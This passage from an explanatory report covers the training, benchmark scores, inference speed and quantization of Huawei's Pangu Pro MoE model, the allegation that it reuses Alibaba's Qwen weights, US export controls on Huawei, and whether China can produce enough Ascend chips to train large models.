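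The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization compared each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. When a prompt was so easy or so hard that all the answers earned the same reward, the algorithm had no better or worse answers to tell apart. The team was concerned that such prompts would only train the model to imitate its own answers, so it excluded them from the calculation. It also selected prompts by how often the current model solved them, to reduce the number of these cases.

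The rewards depended on the task. The team ran the model's programs against test cases, checked its mathematical answers with fixed rules and a language model, and used another model to score its open-ended writing. The team also penalised answers that repeated themselves or broke the required format.

### Scores against Qwen3-32B

Pangu Pro MoE beat Qwen3-32B on 10 of the 17 tests in the team's comparison. Five of the 17 gaps were smaller than half a point, and without them each model won six. These are some of the larger differences, along with one near tie:

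| Benchmark | Subject | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| C-Eval | Knowledge, in Chinese | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 68.1 | 70.9 |
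| MBPP+ | Programming | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 59.6 | 62.6 |

Pangu Pro MoE did better on tests of knowledge, and Qwen3-32B did better on programming and the AIME competitions. This makes sense, since Pangu Pro MoE has more than twice as many parameters to store facts in but uses only half as many for each token. Some of the gaps are small, though. Pangu Pro MoE leads by about 11 questions on GPQA Diamond and trails by less than one problem on AIME 2025.

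The MMLU-Redux scores look wrong. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, so a model should do about as well on it or slightly better. Google's Gemma3-27B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 4 to 5 points higher on MMLU-Redux, but Qwen3-32B scored 6 points lower and Pangu Pro MoE nearly 8 points lower. The team didn't explain these differences, but the models may have answered in different formats that the scoring handled unequally.

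The paper's comparison of models before post-training is also inconsistent. The text names the base version of Qwen3-32B as a rival, but the table gives scores for the older Qwen2.5-32B, which Pangu Pro MoE's base model beat on 12 of 19 tests.

Newer open-weight models score considerably higher. The model card *Solar Open2 250B* lists 86.3 on GPQA Diamond and 86.2 on MMLU-Pro for Upstage's 2026 model, which has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Huawei's openPangu-R-72B-2512, which is much closer to Pangu Pro MoE in total size, scores 83.2 and 84.8.

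### Speed

The team measured how fast Pangu Pro MoE generates text on the Ascend 800I A2, using four accelerator cards and 2,048-token prompts. It compared the model with two unnamed dense models.

| Model | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 1 | 18.44 | 14 |
| Dense, 32 billion | 1 | 16.26 | 15 |
| Dense, 72 billion | 1 | 26.88 | 9 |
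| Pangu Pro MoE | 456 | 99.31 | 1,148 |
| Dense, 32 billion | 336 | 86.34 | 973 |
| Dense, 72 billion | 228 | 97.74 | 583 |

For a single request, Pangu Pro MoE is slightly slower than the 32-billion-parameter model, even though it uses half as many parameters per token. Sending data between chips takes time even when there is little to calculate, and this probably cancels out the time saved on calculation. At 18.44 milliseconds per token, a 10,000-token answer takes about three minutes.

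When handling hundreds of requests at once, Pangu Pro MoE produces 18 percent more text per card than the 32-billion-parameter dense model and 97 percent more than the larger dense model. The 18 percent figure somewhat overstates the lead, because the team allowed about 100 milliseconds per token but the 32-billion-parameter model took only 86, so it might have handled more requests. If its time per token kept rising at the same rate, it would reach about 1,000 tokens per second per card, and Pangu Pro MoE's lead would fall to about 15 percent. The team had also chosen Pangu Pro MoE's shape in simulations that allowed only 50 milliseconds per token on this server, but it published no measurement of throughput at that limit.

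The lead is modest partly because a sparse model saves less under heavy load. With 456 requests, each expert processes an average of 57 tokens at every step, so the chips must read nearly all 72 billion parameters from memory. Pangu Pro MoE still does less arithmetic than the 32-billion-parameter model. It also has fewer layers, which by the team's estimate reduces both the stored keys and values and the traffic between chips by a quarter.

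None of these comparisons isolates the effect of grouping. That would require timing an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size, which the team did not report doing. Xue and colleagues found no measurable difference in time per training step between free and constrained routing, but they made only two runs and used a different cluster.

The advantage is larger when the model processes a prompt, because it can handle all the tokens at once and arithmetic takes up more of the time. Pangu Pro MoE processed 4,828 prompt tokens per second per card, 42 percent more than the 32-billion-parameter model and about three times as many as the 72-billion-parameter model.

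Speculative decoding raised the generation speed to 1,528 tokens per second per card. A small added module predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The speedup depends on how many predictions are correct, and the team's figure of 1,528 assumes a high proportion are. On the Ascend 300I Duo, the model generated 201 tokens per second per card, or 321 with speculative decoding.

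### Accuracy with smaller numbers

The team measured these speeds with a compressed, or quantized, version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory for the weights to about 72 gigabytes, and 4-bit weights would take about 36. Rounding the weights causes small errors, which in a mixture of experts can change which expert scores highest and send a token to the wrong one. The team therefore adjusted the compressed model to keep its router's scores close to the originals. They also used extra sample text for rarely chosen experts, which would otherwise have had too little data for accurate rounding.

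| Points lost | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.20 | 3.68 | 3.40 | 2.53 |

When quantized to 8 bits, the model answers about one fewer question correctly on GPQA Diamond. The team called the 4-bit losses acceptable, but at 4 bits the model loses 3.68 points on LiveCodeBench, more than the 3.0 points by which it trailed Qwen3-32B on that test before quantization.

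## Do the models show that China can train large AI models without Nvidia chips?

Pangu Ultra is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a large language model, but much weaker evidence that China can make enough of those chips to replace Nvidia's, or make them without foreign parts. Pangu Pro MoE adds less evidence than Huawei claimed, because its weights closely match those of an Alibaba model.

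### US export controls on Huawei

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls on chips. Since BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect in May 2019, anyone sending Huawei goods, software or technology covered by US export rules has needed a licence. Officials would normally refuse it, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019).

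That rule did not cover most chips made in Taiwan, because they did not count as American goods. Huawei designs chips but relied on other companies to manufacture them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept supplying it, including with the first Ascend 910. BIS closed this gap in May and August 2020 by requiring foreign factories to get a licence to supply Huawei with chips made using American equipment or software, which practically every advanced factory uses. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, and Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

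Separate rules limit what Nvidia may sell to any customer in China. In October 2022 BIS set thresholds that blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions with slower connections between chips, and BIS blocked those a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic. The US government halted its sale in April 2025, the month Huawei described Pangu Ultra, and allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the faster H200 case by case, but kept the stricter policy for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. None of this relief applies to Huawei, which remains on the Entity List.

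BIS has also acted against the Ascend chips themselves. In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on 13 May 2025, between the two Pangu papers, BIS argued that the chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in goods that they know were made or supplied in violation of export rules, so anyone who uses Ascend chips risks a penalty.

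*U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the guidance as amounting to a ban on anyone, American or foreign, using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The usual licence exceptions do not apply. The US can hardly enforce such a ban inside China, but the ban can deter companies elsewhere that do business with Americans. This works against Huawei's purpose in releasing Pangu Pro MoE, because a foreign company that followed the model card's instructions would run the model on these chips.

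BIS also addressed the possibility that Chinese developers could rent chips abroad instead of buying them. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the agency warned in a policy statement issued with the guidance that suppliers may need a licence to equip a data centre that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China.

### What Pangu Ultra shows about Ascend

Huawei completed Pangu Ultra's pre-training on 8,192 Ascend chips and says they ran at just over half of their peak speed. It has not published the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can test the result directly, but the technical details of the run are consistent with one another.

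The run also depended on unusual expertise, since Huawei's engineers rewrote basic operations for chips their own company had designed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for running the finished model. The reported problems were instability, slow connections between chips and weaker software.

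These accounts are compatible. Pangu Ultra shows that a team with full knowledge of the hardware could train a large model on it in early 2025, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that a skilled outside team could not yet reliably do the same.

### The allegation that Pangu Pro MoE began as Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means using an existing model's weights to start a larger one and then training it further. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compared the resulting patterns between models. The patterns for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927 (0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs), compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most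 pairs of models.

Zhang and Goldstein later measured this method's accuracy at 99.6 percent on a general test of model lineage, but a correlation of 0.927 is not conclusive. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of unrelated models in *Who Built This Model?*, and five pairs scored above 0.927.

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, found much stronger evidence and concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses Qwen's weights. Each model represents a token as a list of numbers. For 101,486 tokens common to both vocabularies, Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For related models, this rotation is close to a reordering of the numbers. The match scored 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, while by Zhang's formula unrelated models would almost never exceed about 280. In a control experiment, models trained on the same text from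 different random starting weights did not match, so similar training data is an unlikely explanation.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). Huawei's published code contained Qwen copyright notices, which the lab attributed to its use of other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing code is common and does not imply that the lab also reused Qwen's weights, but it does not explain Zhang's result. HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

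Days after the denial, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a letter called *True Story of Pangu*. The writer accused colleagues of relabelling rival models but said the team had trained Pangu Ultra from scratch. The letter is weak evidence for either claim because its writer is unidentified.

Upcycling would undermine the claim that Huawei produced the model without Nvidia. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, presumably on Nvidia chips. For a model with 14.7 billion parameters, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Pangu Pro MoE's own pre-training. More than half of the computation behind the model would then have come from Alibaba, and Qwen would have contributed an unknown amount to its benchmark scores. Huawei would also have skipped the early part of training, when a model starts from random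 weights. Upcycling would not affect the chip speeds Huawei reported, because training on 13 trillion tokens is a large job whatever the starting weights, and a finished model runs equally fast wherever its weights came from.

### Ascend-trained models in 2026

Later models have strengthened the case that Ascend chips can train large models. Huawei reports that it pre-trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, released in July 2026, on about 34 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Pangu Ultra. But the model uses only 18 billion of its 505 billion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of Pangu Ultra's total. A cluster the size of Pangu Ultra's could do that in about ten weeks, even at the 30 percent utilization Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE.

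In September 2026, Huawei also published the training code. This may matter more than the model, because much of Pangu Ultra's efficiency came from software that other developers did not have. With the code, they can start from a working setup instead of building their own.

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. This is useful evidence because the developer was a Huawei customer rather than Huawei itself, although Huawei may well have helped. Engineers have also used Ascend chips for the post-training of a DeepSeek model. This is weaker evidence that the chips can train a model from scratch, since post-training starts from a finished base model and usually takes a small fraction of the computation.

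The table compares Huawei's training runs with some that used Nvidia chips. The figures for Huawei's models come from the rule above, Meta published the figure for Llama, and the other two are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Chips | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 2025 | Ascend | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 2026 | Ascend | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | 2025 | Ascend | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
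| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Nvidia | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | Nvidia | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | Nvidia | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Pangu Ultra was a large training run, using about half as much computation as GPT-4. But Grok 4, released three months later, used nearly 50 times as much as Pangu Ultra. None of the three Huawei runs tested Ascend at that scale, where tens of thousands of chips must work together and some fail every day.

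### Can China make enough Ascend chips?

A training run like Pangu Ultra's needs only a small part of Huawei's yearly chip output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would be enough for 24 clusters the size of Pangu Ultra's. Other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number.

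Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips looks small beside the largest training runs. At Pangu Ultra's speed per chip, they would need about seven months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, or about half as long if they were all 910Cs, which combine two processors in one package. This estimate assumes Huawei could keep 200,000 chips as busy as it kept 8,192, which nobody has shown. Using them all for one training run would also leave no new chips for anyone else, including companies that need them to run finished models.

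Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic and uses nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power is probably a smaller obstacle than the number of chips needed. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones but that linking them in clusters could make up the difference.

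SMIC's production capacity limits how many chips Huawei can build. The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC therefore has to draw the same fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

Chinese companies have kept trying to buy Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, after the US government agreed to allow sales of the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of them for 2026, about three times what Nvidia had in stock. Chinese officials had been pressing the companies to buy domestic chips. The companies would have had little reason to order so many H200s if Ascend chips had been plentiful and as easy to use.

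### Foreign parts in Ascend chips

Training a model "entirely on Ascend" means using no Nvidia chips, but the Ascend chips themselves may contain foreign parts. The two main components of an AI chip package are the processor die, which is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Investigators have found foreign-made versions of both in Ascend chips.

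In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, later cited government officials who estimated that there were more than 2 million such dies. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, or several years of output at the rate Kessler estimated.

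Pangu Ultra's cluster most likely consisted of 910Bs, and 8,192 dies would be less than half a percent of that stock. Huawei has not said who manufactured the chips, so TSMC could have made all or none of them. The training run is therefore evidence about Huawei's chip design and software, but it does not show whether Chinese factories could have supplied the hardware.

Memory may be harder to replace. TechInsights found high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in 910C chips it examined in 2025. The US had restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024, and Huawei could have bought its supply before then. Once any stockpile runs out, Huawei will need a domestic source, but Chinese manufacturers had little experience with this kind of memory. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would go on sale in 2026 with high-bandwidth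 memory that Huawei had designed itself.
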